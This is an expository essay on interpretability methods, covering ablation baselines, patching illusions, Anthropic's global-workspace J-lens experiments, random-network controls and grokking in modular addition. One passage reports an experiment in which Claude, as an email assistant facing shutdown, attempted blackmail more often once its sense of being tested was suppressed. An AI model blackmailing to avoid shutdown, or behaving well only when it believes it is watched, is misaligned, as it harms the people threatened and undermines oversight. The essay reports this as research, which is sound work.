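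The outcome also depends on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. To test whether Wang's 26 heads are enough, they have to replace the outputs of the other 118. Suppose one of those 118 heads outputs 10 on half the prompts and 12 on the rest. Setting its output to zero removes a large, steady contribution that later layers may rely on for reasons unrelated to names. Replacing the output with its average, 11, removes only the information about which prompt is which. Copying in the head's output from a randomly chosen prompt also removes that information, but later layers still receive a 10 or a 12, as usual. The same circuit can therefore get three different faithfulness scores, which are hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers did the ablation.

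The head also never outputs the average, 11. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often push activations away from the values a network produces by itself. It cites Lindsey and colleagues for experiments that multiplied the strength of features by up to 15. An unusual value can be harmless if later layers treat it much as they would a normal one. It can also set off computations that no real prompt would, in which case the experiment no longer shows how the network normally works.

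A patch can even succeed through a pathway that the network never uses. Imagine two neurons, u and w. On real prompts, u is 1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but it has no effect on later layers. A positive w would push the answer towards Mary, but w is 0 on every real prompt. So neither neuron helps choose the name, which reaches the output by some other route. Suppose a researcher looks for the direction across these two neurons along which a patch changes the answer most. That direction is exactly halfway between the u and w axes. Written as (u, w), the clean state is (1, 0) and the corrupted state is (−1, 0). Patching along the halfway direction adds (1, 1) to the corrupted state, which gives (0, 1). This switches w on and raises Mary's score, so the researcher seems to have found where the network stores the name.

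A simple check for this case is to copy both neurons whole, which would have given (1, 0) and changed nothing. Gershman calls such errors "localization illusions". He adds that researchers can change a network's output in a specific way by editing weights outside the part they had identified as responsible. Being able to control a behaviour is therefore weak evidence about where the network normally produces it.

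Finally, more than one circuit can pass the same tests. If either of two heads can supply the answer, a circuit with only the first is faithful and minimal, and so is a circuit with only the second, although they have no head in common. The completeness criterion is meant to catch this. Removing the first head disables the circuit that relies on it but not the whole model, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. A thorough check would repeat the comparison for every set of heads, but GPT-2 has too many to test, so researchers check a selection and rival circuits can still pass.

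These problems call for extra measurements, and some are now available as software. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (networks that score the answers of other models), records a component's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates their mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. It then calculates how far a patched activation a lies from the usual range:

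D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

For a single number, D is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The library flags a patch if D is above 2, and labels it "pernicious" if its effect is also at least a tenth of the difference under study. This would catch the illusion with two neurons, because w never varies on real prompts and any other value is far out of range.

I would be wary of the default settings, though the idea is sound.

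When an activation consists of many numbers, D is large even for ordinary inputs. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, and for a normal distribution with that many dimensions, D is typically about 28, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything unless the distance is rescaled. A genuine mechanism would also produce a large effect. Researchers can use the label "pernicious" to decide where to look again, but they still have to find out which pathway the patch went through.

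### A hypothesis about the brain, tested in Claude

Whereas Wang and colleagues looked for the parts behind a behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started from a theory of the brain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many of these processors can read. People can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives posture and breathing as examples of what the brain handles outside the workspace.

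The team, at Anthropic, wanted to know whether language models have developed something that does the same job. They take no position on whether models have experiences. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and began with the representations that a model can put into words. To find these, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, it measures how a slight change in an activation h would change the activations in the last layer, at the same position in the text and at all later ones:

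J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The derivative is averaged over many positions in a thousand prompts because, on a single prompt, it would mix the model's general readiness to use a word with what the model is doing in that context. Combining J with the matrix that turns last-layer activations into scores for words gives one direction for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. If an activation points strongly along the direction for "spider", the model is on average more likely to produce "spider" now or later.

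Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for another. They measured how much of the activation lay along the direction for "spider" (c₁) and how much along the direction for "ant" (c₂), and exchanged the two amounts:

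h_new = h + (c₂ − c₁) v_spider + (c₁ − c₂) v_ant

If c₁ were 4 and c₂ were 0.5, the swap would subtract 3.5 units of "spider" and add 3.5 units of "ant". It changes nothing at right angles to these two directions. After the swap, the model answered 6.

No one can make such a swap in a brain. An experimenter with electrodes can stimulate cells, but cannot find the pattern for one thought, replace it with the pattern for another, and leave the rest of the brain's activity untouched. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, write that this "remains a dream for neuroscientists" in the first of three invited reviews that Anthropic published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

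### What the swaps changed

Across 50 questions with one unstated intermediate step, swapping that step changed the top answer to the expected one in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. This result could be misleading, because the direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. The team therefore also swapped the answers themselves, at different depths in the network. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model computes the animal before the number of legs.

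The theory also predicts that many processes can read the same content. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials. It failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. At double strength it worked in 101 trials, but this gain is ambiguous because the model may never produce the resulting amounts by itself. In the spider example, doubling the swap would leave −3 units of "spider" and 7.5 of "ant".

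The most informative results came from tasks that need the same information for different purposes, where a swap changed some behaviours and left others alone. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the words of the question that followed. When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. The lens had listed "Spanish" about equally often in every task, so its presence there did not show that the model was using it.

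An experiment on line lengths gave the complementary result. Sonnet 4.5 can keep track of the number of characters in a line to break it at the right place. When the model was only continuing the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently has the count in both cases, but the count is in a form that the swap can change only when the task is to report it.

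Gurnee and colleagues then split the representation of a concept into two parts, one that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance in the representations of intermediate steps, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. Later layers might have been using the remainder to rebuild the missing lens part, much as later heads can make up for an ablated one. To test this, the team swapped the remainder again while holding the relevant lens directions at their values from an untouched run, a control that neuroscientists have no way to apply to part of a thought. The success rate fell to 6%.

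In an experiment closer to a lesion, they also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero and badly damaged translation and sonnet writing. It barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, or finding a passage in a text. Arithmetic suffered much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own output.

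### Critics of the workspace

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark, but the workspace theory is their own and they exchanged several rounds of comments with Gurnee and colleagues before publication, so their objections are more informative than their praise. In the brain, content enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden all-or-nothing amplification, and the draft they first read had not shown this in the language model. In response, Gurnee and colleagues blended the numerical codes of two country names in varying proportions and put the mixture into ordinary sentences. In early layers the activation changed smoothly with the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the network it jumped to one country or the other.

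Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a task from human psychology that sets deliberate control against habit. The model reads a passage that implies France without naming it, and must either name the country or avoid naming it. Removing the lens direction for "France" in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it use the name about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it. This is a good use of an analogy because neuroscience supplied an experiment that interpretability researchers might not have thought of, and the result can be judged by what happened in the network.

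The brain sustains its workspace with loops of activity, whereas a language model passes activations through its layers once for each word. About 25 lens directions are active at a time, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, although many of the 25 are facets of one idea.

Patrick Butlin and colleagues, AI consciousness researchers who wrote the second review, accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single system. For example, words useful for arithmetic and words useful for stories might influence later layers by separate mechanisms. Butlin and colleagues also note that the J-lens selects directions for their effect on later words, so we should expect it to pick out unusually influential ones. This weakens the evidence from broadcasting more than the evidence from the Spanish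 passage, where the same direction mattered for some tasks and not for others.

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, is much more hostile. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he calls the J-lens's set of representations an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter item on the dispute, he thinks the team dropped most of the theory's requirements except those that naturally accompany the ability to report. He also notes that the logit lens, an older and simpler tool, captures much of the same structure, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. His complaint is a good argument against the word "workspace", and a stronger one against any inference to consciousness. But it doesn't explain away the results of the swaps, whose predictions could easily have failed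 and did fail in many individual trials.

It matters more whether the results hold beyond Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Sonnet 4.5's internals. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two junior colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Nanda is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and regards the core claims as replicated. But swaps had only a weak effect on what the model reported. The tests across languages worked, while those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the experimenters made mistakes or because Qwen is less capable.

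On two-step questions, swapping the answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. A model might represent Paris as roughly "French" plus "capital city", without working out the country and then looking up its capital. Changing "France" would then change the answer even though the model took no second step. The difference in depth that Gurnee and colleagues measured makes this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, but in Qwen the same successful swap fits either explanation.

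### Which cause did the swap change?

The lens directions overlap because the vocabulary has more words than an activation has numbers. Changing "spider" therefore also slightly changes the reading for words with nearby directions, so even a numerically exact edit doesn't change only the intended concept. Nanda expects this to matter more for interventions than for reading. The lens only approximates a concept's true direction, so removing the lens direction leaves some of the concept behind, and strengthening the edit to compensate also amplifies the error.

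In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading, which suggests that the model represented the scenario as artificial. The team removed the directions for these and related words and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

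The team concludes that recognising the test had helped restrain the model from blackmail. Nanda thinks this is probably partly right, but he offers what he calls a boring alternative. Removing the direction for "test" makes the model less likely to write the word, and not writing "this is a test" changes how it reasons afterwards. The blackmail might then result from the missing sentence, regardless of whether the model recognised the test while reading. Researchers could compare these explanations by forbidding the words in the output without changing the activations, then checking whether blackmail rises as much.

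A neuroscientist with a comparable result would first have to ask whether the light had reached neighbouring cells, whether the animal had recovered or tired between sessions, and whether another animal would have behaved differently anyway. Gurnee and colleagues know exactly which numbers they changed and can start every run from the same model, so they can go straight to Nanda's question, and the experiment that would settle it is easy to run. But they have to think of an alternative explanation before they can test it, and exact control over the network does not show which alternatives to consider.

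## Untrained networks as controls: the dead salmon test

For nearly every interpretability result, the method might have produced something just as convincing if there had been nothing to find. Researchers can check this by running the method on a system that certainly lacks what they are looking for. Neuroscience's best-known example of such a system is a dead salmon.

### A salmon in the scanner

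Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which roughly follow changes in brain activity. Researchers divide the image into small boxes called voxels and test whether the signal in each one differs between periods of task and rest. Bennett, Baird and colleagues applied this procedure to a dead salmon in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling.

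A voxel counted as active if chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tests (p < 0.001) and the voxel belonged to a group of at least three. Of the 8,064 voxels searched, 16 passed. Some formed a cluster in the brain cavity, and in the later journal version Bennett and colleagues also report a smaller one in the spinal column.

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 voxels and none responds to the task. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, so about 10 will pass. If the tests are independent, the probability that none passes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. By the same reasoning, the salmon should have had about 8 active voxels. It had 16, which is not very strange, because neighbouring voxels are correlated, so false positives tend to come in groups.

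The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 10,000 voxels and an error rate of 5%, each voxel must reach p < 0.000005, and the expected number of false positives falls from 10 to 0.05. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections. One limits the probability of any false positive in the whole image, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. Neither correction left any active voxels in the salmon, even when the researchers raised the limit from 5% to 25%.

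Every major fMRI software package already included such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 used one, but only 9 of 42 researchers at a conference poster session did. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize, and the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

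This lesson applies to neural networks because interpretability researchers also search many places with a test that sometimes succeeds by chance. Complete access to the network makes false positives more likely because there are more places to search. If someone used the salmon study's threshold to test all 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku against a property that none of them represents, about 30,000 would pass.

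### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

The salmon's active voxels came from random noise, which a stricter threshold removes. An untrained network's weights are also random, but they stay fixed, so its activations depend on the input in a perfectly repeatable way. Researchers can therefore find real patterns in the activations that have nothing to do with learning, and correcting for multiple comparisons will not remove them.

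Researchers met this problem early with saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a classifier on images with shuffled labels, so that it could learn nothing useful about what the images showed.

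Some maps hardly changed during the randomisation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and the outline of a bird stayed visible in its maps throughout. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. Several others gave sensible-looking explanations of a handwritten zero for a network that was trained on random labels and did no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to edge detection, which needs neither a trained model nor data. People find the outline of a bird convincing as an explanation because they would have looked at the bird themselves.

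Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each model. The first version was the trained model, and the second had the weights from before training. In the third, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. The fourth was randomized in the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each word. As a negative control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, so that even a repeated word gave a different input each time.

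They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, score them:

1. Llama reads texts on which the feature is strongly active and writes a description of what they have in common.
2. It then sees further texts with some words marked. In some texts the marks show where the feature was active, and in others they do not.
3. Using only the description, it judges which texts have correct marks.

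The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for the random models were close to those for the trained models and well above those for the noise control. This held across model sizes and layers, and in a partial repeat that trained the autoencoders on ten times as much text.

The features themselves help explain why. In an untrained model, one feature responded to the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, essays or a driver's documents. Llama can easily describe such a feature and predict where it will be active, but the feature only detects a word that was already in the input. Random layers can preserve this kind of structure. If x = Dz is the kind of sparse sum that an autoencoder looks for, with directions D and strengths z, then multiplying by random weights W gives

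Wx = (WD)z

z stays the same when the directions change, so an autoencoder may still recover it. Real layers also apply a nonlinear function, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They did not establish which effect matters more.

They also found a difference that didn't show in the average scores. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, while features in random models mostly responded to only one or a few. Some features of the trained models responded to many words and still had accurate descriptions. In random models, descriptions generally became less accurate as the range of words grew.

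In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Heap and colleagues suggested that sparse autoencoders give limited insight into what a model computes. They later narrowed the claim, saying that sparse autoencoders may well capture learned computation but that a high average score is insufficient evidence of it. The narrower claim is better, because similar scores for trained and random models don't show that the autoencoders capture the same thing in both, and Heap and colleagues had already found one measurement that separated the two.

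### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for a much broader reform, in which researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. The alternative may be a random network. A researcher computes some score T for the trained network, such as the accuracy of an explanation, then repeats the whole analysis on B random networks and calculates

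p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 random networks and the usual 5% threshold, the trained network fails the test if five or more of them do at least as well.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than random guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. Random guessing was too weak a baseline because the words of a review reveal much of its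 sentiment, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers.

The accuracy of these probes is therefore poor evidence of what BERT's training added, though training may still have taught it something about sentiment. In a third experiment, on the locations of places, the trained model did pass. Probes could predict latitude and longitude fairly well from Pythia's embeddings alone (R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect). Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while trained layers slightly improved it. The model had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

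More generally, the paper describes an explanation e as a simplified model that should answer certain questions q about the network. Its error is

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer, e's answer)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. For a circuit, the question might be what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is switched off. Researchers would state which questions they chose and which kinds of explanation they allowed, then report the error, its uncertainty and the result for random networks. They would also say whether other explanations fit equally well, as rival circuits often do.

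Judging explanations by their usefulness does not remove the need for this test because, as the paper points out, a practical benchmark can also return dead salmons. A probe that flags dangerous requests may be useful, but if it works equally well on a random network, it is detecting words, and its success is not evidence about the model's reasoning. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and does not require everyone to write out the notation. It also calls the comparison with a random network "a low bar". If a method passes, its finding depends on training but may still misdescribe the mechanism.

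### An untrained twin

The salmon was a poor match for a human subject because it had a different brain, was dead, and could not have understood the photographs even when it was alive. A better control would be the same person's brain with the anatomy intact and everything learned removed, which neuroscientists can't make. They can raise an animal in the dark to deprive it of visual experience, but its brain still develops and it still learns from its other senses.

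This control is easy to make for a network. A researcher keeps the architecture, draws new random weights and runs the same analysis on the same inputs, as many times as necessary. Drawing the weights takes almost no compute, although Heap and colleagues had to train a new autoencoder for every random model. A control network with the same architecture but trained on shuffled data requires another training run, which is practical for a small classifier but very expensive for a frontier model.

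Since researchers can choose what the twin keeps, they also have to decide which comparison is fair:

| Control | What it shares with the trained network | What a better result for the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed something |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also the learned representation of each word | The trained layers contributed something |
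| Training on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and training procedure | The network learned the true link between inputs and labels |
| Training on different data | Architecture and training procedure | The content of the data made a difference |

Pythia's results on geography would probably have looked more impressive against a control with every weight randomized, including the embeddings, because information already in the trained embeddings would then have been attributed to the later layers. The size of the random weights also matters, because training changes the typical size of a network's weights. Heap and colleagues found that random models whose weights matched the trained model's in size resembled it more than the model with its original starting weights did. A researcher who used only the starting weights as a control might mistake a change in scale for learned structure.

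*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small language models with recordings from human brains. It uses random weights only as a reference point, since a random model still has the same architecture and tokenizer. Its main comparison is between models trained in the same way, either on simple stories or on computer code. This is a better control for a claim about content, because both models have learned something.

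The same control can also give opposite results for similar models. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests networks that process electrical recordings from the scalp. A trained network called REVE scored 0.767 (chance is 0.5) at telling two forms of dementia apart, while copies with random weights scored 0.574. On another diagnostic task, a trained network called BIOT scored 0.836 and its random copy 0.835. Based on the trained scores alone, BIOT would have seemed to provide stronger evidence that training helped.

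BIOT used only one random twin, and a single draw can mislead. As a related control, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablates randomly chosen attention heads instead of those in a proposed circuit. In one model, ablating the first random set raised a score from 4% to 36%. Eight more random sets gave an average of 8%, and the cause of the first result remained unclear.

### Randomising the tool

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and randomise the tool they use to study it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on open-weight models with three restricted versions. One had its feature directions fixed at random, another had the weights that decide when each feature is active fixed at random, and the third could move its directions only a limited distance from a random start. The restricted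 versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. When the researchers used features to edit what the model says about a subject, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

The version with limited movement can still learn a great deal. Each direction can turn until its cosine similarity with its starting point (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) falls to 0.8. It can then have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction that suits the data and is at right angles to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the main model in the study, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The other two versions also leave part of the autoencoder free to learn. The good scores of all three versions are a serious problem for the scoring methods, but weaker evidence that ordinary autoencoders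 have found nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues have more direct evidence from artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the features in the more realistic of two settings, although those three accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect the changes that further training leaves in a model's activations. As a control, the team replaced the autoencoder's directions with random ones, and detection worked just as well. They kept the finding about the model, dropped any claim about the autoencoder's features, and noted that they had tried only one random set.

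### How often researchers use these controls

Bennett and colleagues reported what share of fMRI papers in each journal corrected for multiple comparisons. Nobody seems to have made a similar count of random-network controls in interpretability. The closest is *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which audited ten well-known papers to see whether they stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. By Lin and Liu's standard, none included a test that could have falsified those assumptions, and three included a partial check. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the results are weak evidence about the field as a whole, and they did not record random-network controls separately.

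Individual papers that use these controls are easy to find. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the 2018 weight test to its own saliency maps. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) responds to Heap and colleagues by comparing each labelled group of features with a random group of the same size from the same layers. But researchers who know about these controls don't always use them. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) cites a genomics interpretability audit that recommends comparing scores with a random baseline, then reports some of its own scores without one.

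## Known training: running a network's development again

Comparing a trained network with an untrained twin shows whether training affected a result. Researchers who have the training data and code can also repeat the training and check whether the same mechanism forms again. Evolutionary biologists would like to rerun the history of life in the same way, and have done so on a small scale with bacteria.

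### Replaying evolution in a flask

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past, erasing everything that followed and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve a second time. "The bad news," he wrote, "is that we can't possibly perform the experiment." *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that Gould described two different experiments. One restarts the tape from identical conditions, so that only chance can change the outcome, while the other alters some small detail at the start.

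Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone in 1988, and his laboratory has kept them going ever since. Every day, someone moves a hundredth of each population into fresh solution, where the bacteria double six or seven times. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. These samples serve as a fossil record, and because the bacteria revive when thawed, researchers can restart evolution from any of them.

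The solution contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, no population used the citrate. By generation 31,500, one population contained cells that could, and it grew several-fold. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that the other eleven still could not use citrate after 70,000 generations.

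Two explanations were plausible. The trait might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might need a more ordinary mutation that works only in cells with certain earlier mutations, which would make it contingent on that population's history. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, used frozen cells from different dates to test these explanations. If the first were right, cells from any date should be equally likely to evolve the trait.

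Researchers revived clones from 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The ability to use citrate did not evolve among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from clones of the first 15,000 generations. It evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later. By then, some earlier mutation had made the ability possible, though it still evolved rarely.

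The replays showed when the change happened, but not what it was. Later studies, including *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018), have pieced together an explanation. Using citrate was slightly beneficial to the ancestor, but cells that were rapidly getting better at using glucose would have outcompeted any early citrate user. Those improvements then made citrate use harmful. Further mutations made it slightly beneficial again, and by then large improvements on glucose had become rare, so weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

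Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, criticize the emphasis on contingency. Their group has produced other citrate-using mutants of *E. coli*, although Blount and colleagues note in their 2018 review that this took prolonged and intense selection for the trait. Both findings can be right, because the trait may be attainable for bacteria that must use citrate or starve, yet still depend on chance events in a population's history when glucose is added to the flask every day.

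The review also surveys 51 laboratory studies. Populations that start out identical usually improve in similar ways, but they differ more in particular traits than in overall fitness, and still more in their genes. In Lenski's experiment, many of the same genes mutated in several populations, but rarely at the same position in the DNA.

### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers can run both of Gould's experiments on networks. Bacteria from one clone still mutate at random, but repeating a training run with the same data, code and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights) should produce the same network, apart from rounding differences that can arise when hardware adds numbers in a different order. The informative experiment for networks is therefore Gould's second one, in which researchers can choose which detail to change.

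The classic case for studying how a mechanism forms is a small network that learns to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the kind of network behind today's language models, on addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

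The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and it happened with all five random seeds shown.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents that point by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b, then combines the two:

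cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These give the point for the sum. Going past 113 takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the same point. Finally, the network compares the sum with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. The network studied in most detail uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

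This account has passed more demanding tests than most explanations of a network's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that, for 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of each neuron's variance. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output makes its predictions much worse, and removing everything else reduces the error score by 70%.

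Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could go back through the training run and watch it form. One measure scored the network's output with only the five frequencies kept, and another scored its output on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. The circular mechanism grew between passes 1,400 and 9,400, although accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved. Accuracy jumped only after that, while the memorised answers were fading, so the apparently sudden improvement came at the end of a gradual process.

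Reruns with altered settings helped to explain the jump. The researchers had used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without it or a similar constraint, grokking did not occur. The circular mechanism needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it once it works. When the researchers supplied enough extra training pairs, performance on training pairs and unseen pairs improved together, with no delay.

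### More than one way to add

Nothing in the task favours frequency 14 over frequency 15. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns one frequency into another without changing the rules of addition. The starting weights and the sample of training pairs presumably determined which five frequencies this network used.

Larger differences are also possible. Zhong and colleagues (2023) named the algorithm above the Clock. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they showed that different hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task.

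It is easy to construct an alternative on the same circle. Suppose a network adds the two points themselves instead of their angles. Trigonometry gives

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

and the same formula for the sines, with sin(w(a+b)/2) at the end. The result lies along half the angle of the sum, so doubling the angle gives the answer. However, its length depends on how far apart a and b are. At frequency 1, two equal numbers give a length of 2, while numbers 56 apart give a length of only 0.03, which leaves almost no direction to read. The network would need another frequency for such pairs. At frequency 2, the same pair gives a length of nearly 2.

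Both methods can get every answer right, so accuracy tests cannot distinguish them. Examining the network's internals can, because the strength of the internal signal depends on the gap between a and b in only one of the methods. A researcher who had studied only one network could easily assume that all networks trained on the task use the same method.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, however, argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different circuits. The two positions are compatible because networks may share a description at one of Marr's levels and differ at a more detailed one. The number of algorithms then depends on how much detail the description includes.

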